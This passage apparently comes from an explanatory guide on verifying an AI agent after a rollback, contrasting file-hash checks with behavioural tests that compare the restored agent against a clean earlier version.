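After a rollback, an operator can compare hashes quickly and exactly. But a match doesn't cover files missing from the manifest or show that the recorded file was good. The hash of Bob's damaged file, for example, would have matched the latest version in Git.

Behavioural tests can reveal the effects of something nobody recorded, but only on the cases they include. If version 8's leftover note affects one email in 50, a test on 100 random emails has a 13% chance of including no affected emails. Tests aimed at what version 8 did are more sensitive. The shop could send several complaints about late parcels to both the restored agent and a clean copy of version 7 with the old memory, then compare the answers. It should send each email a few times, because answers can vary by chance.

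An agent may also use different evidence yet give the same final answer. In another experiment by Yi and colleagues, agents judged scientific claims using search results from sound or faulty hardware. In seven combinations of model, claim and faulty data, the agent consistently cited different evidence but reached the same verdict. The shop's test should therefore record which notes the agent reads as well as what it replies, since version 7 might read the refund note and still answer correctly nine times out of ten.

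It makes sense to compare hashes first, because a wrong file makes any behavioural test hard to interpret. The benchmark *SecondChance* (2026) similarly checks state hashes, database values and recorded tool outputs before it lets a restored agent act. If the hashes match but the restored agent still behaves differently from the clean copy by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably something missing from the manifest. The operator should find it and add it before the next promotion.
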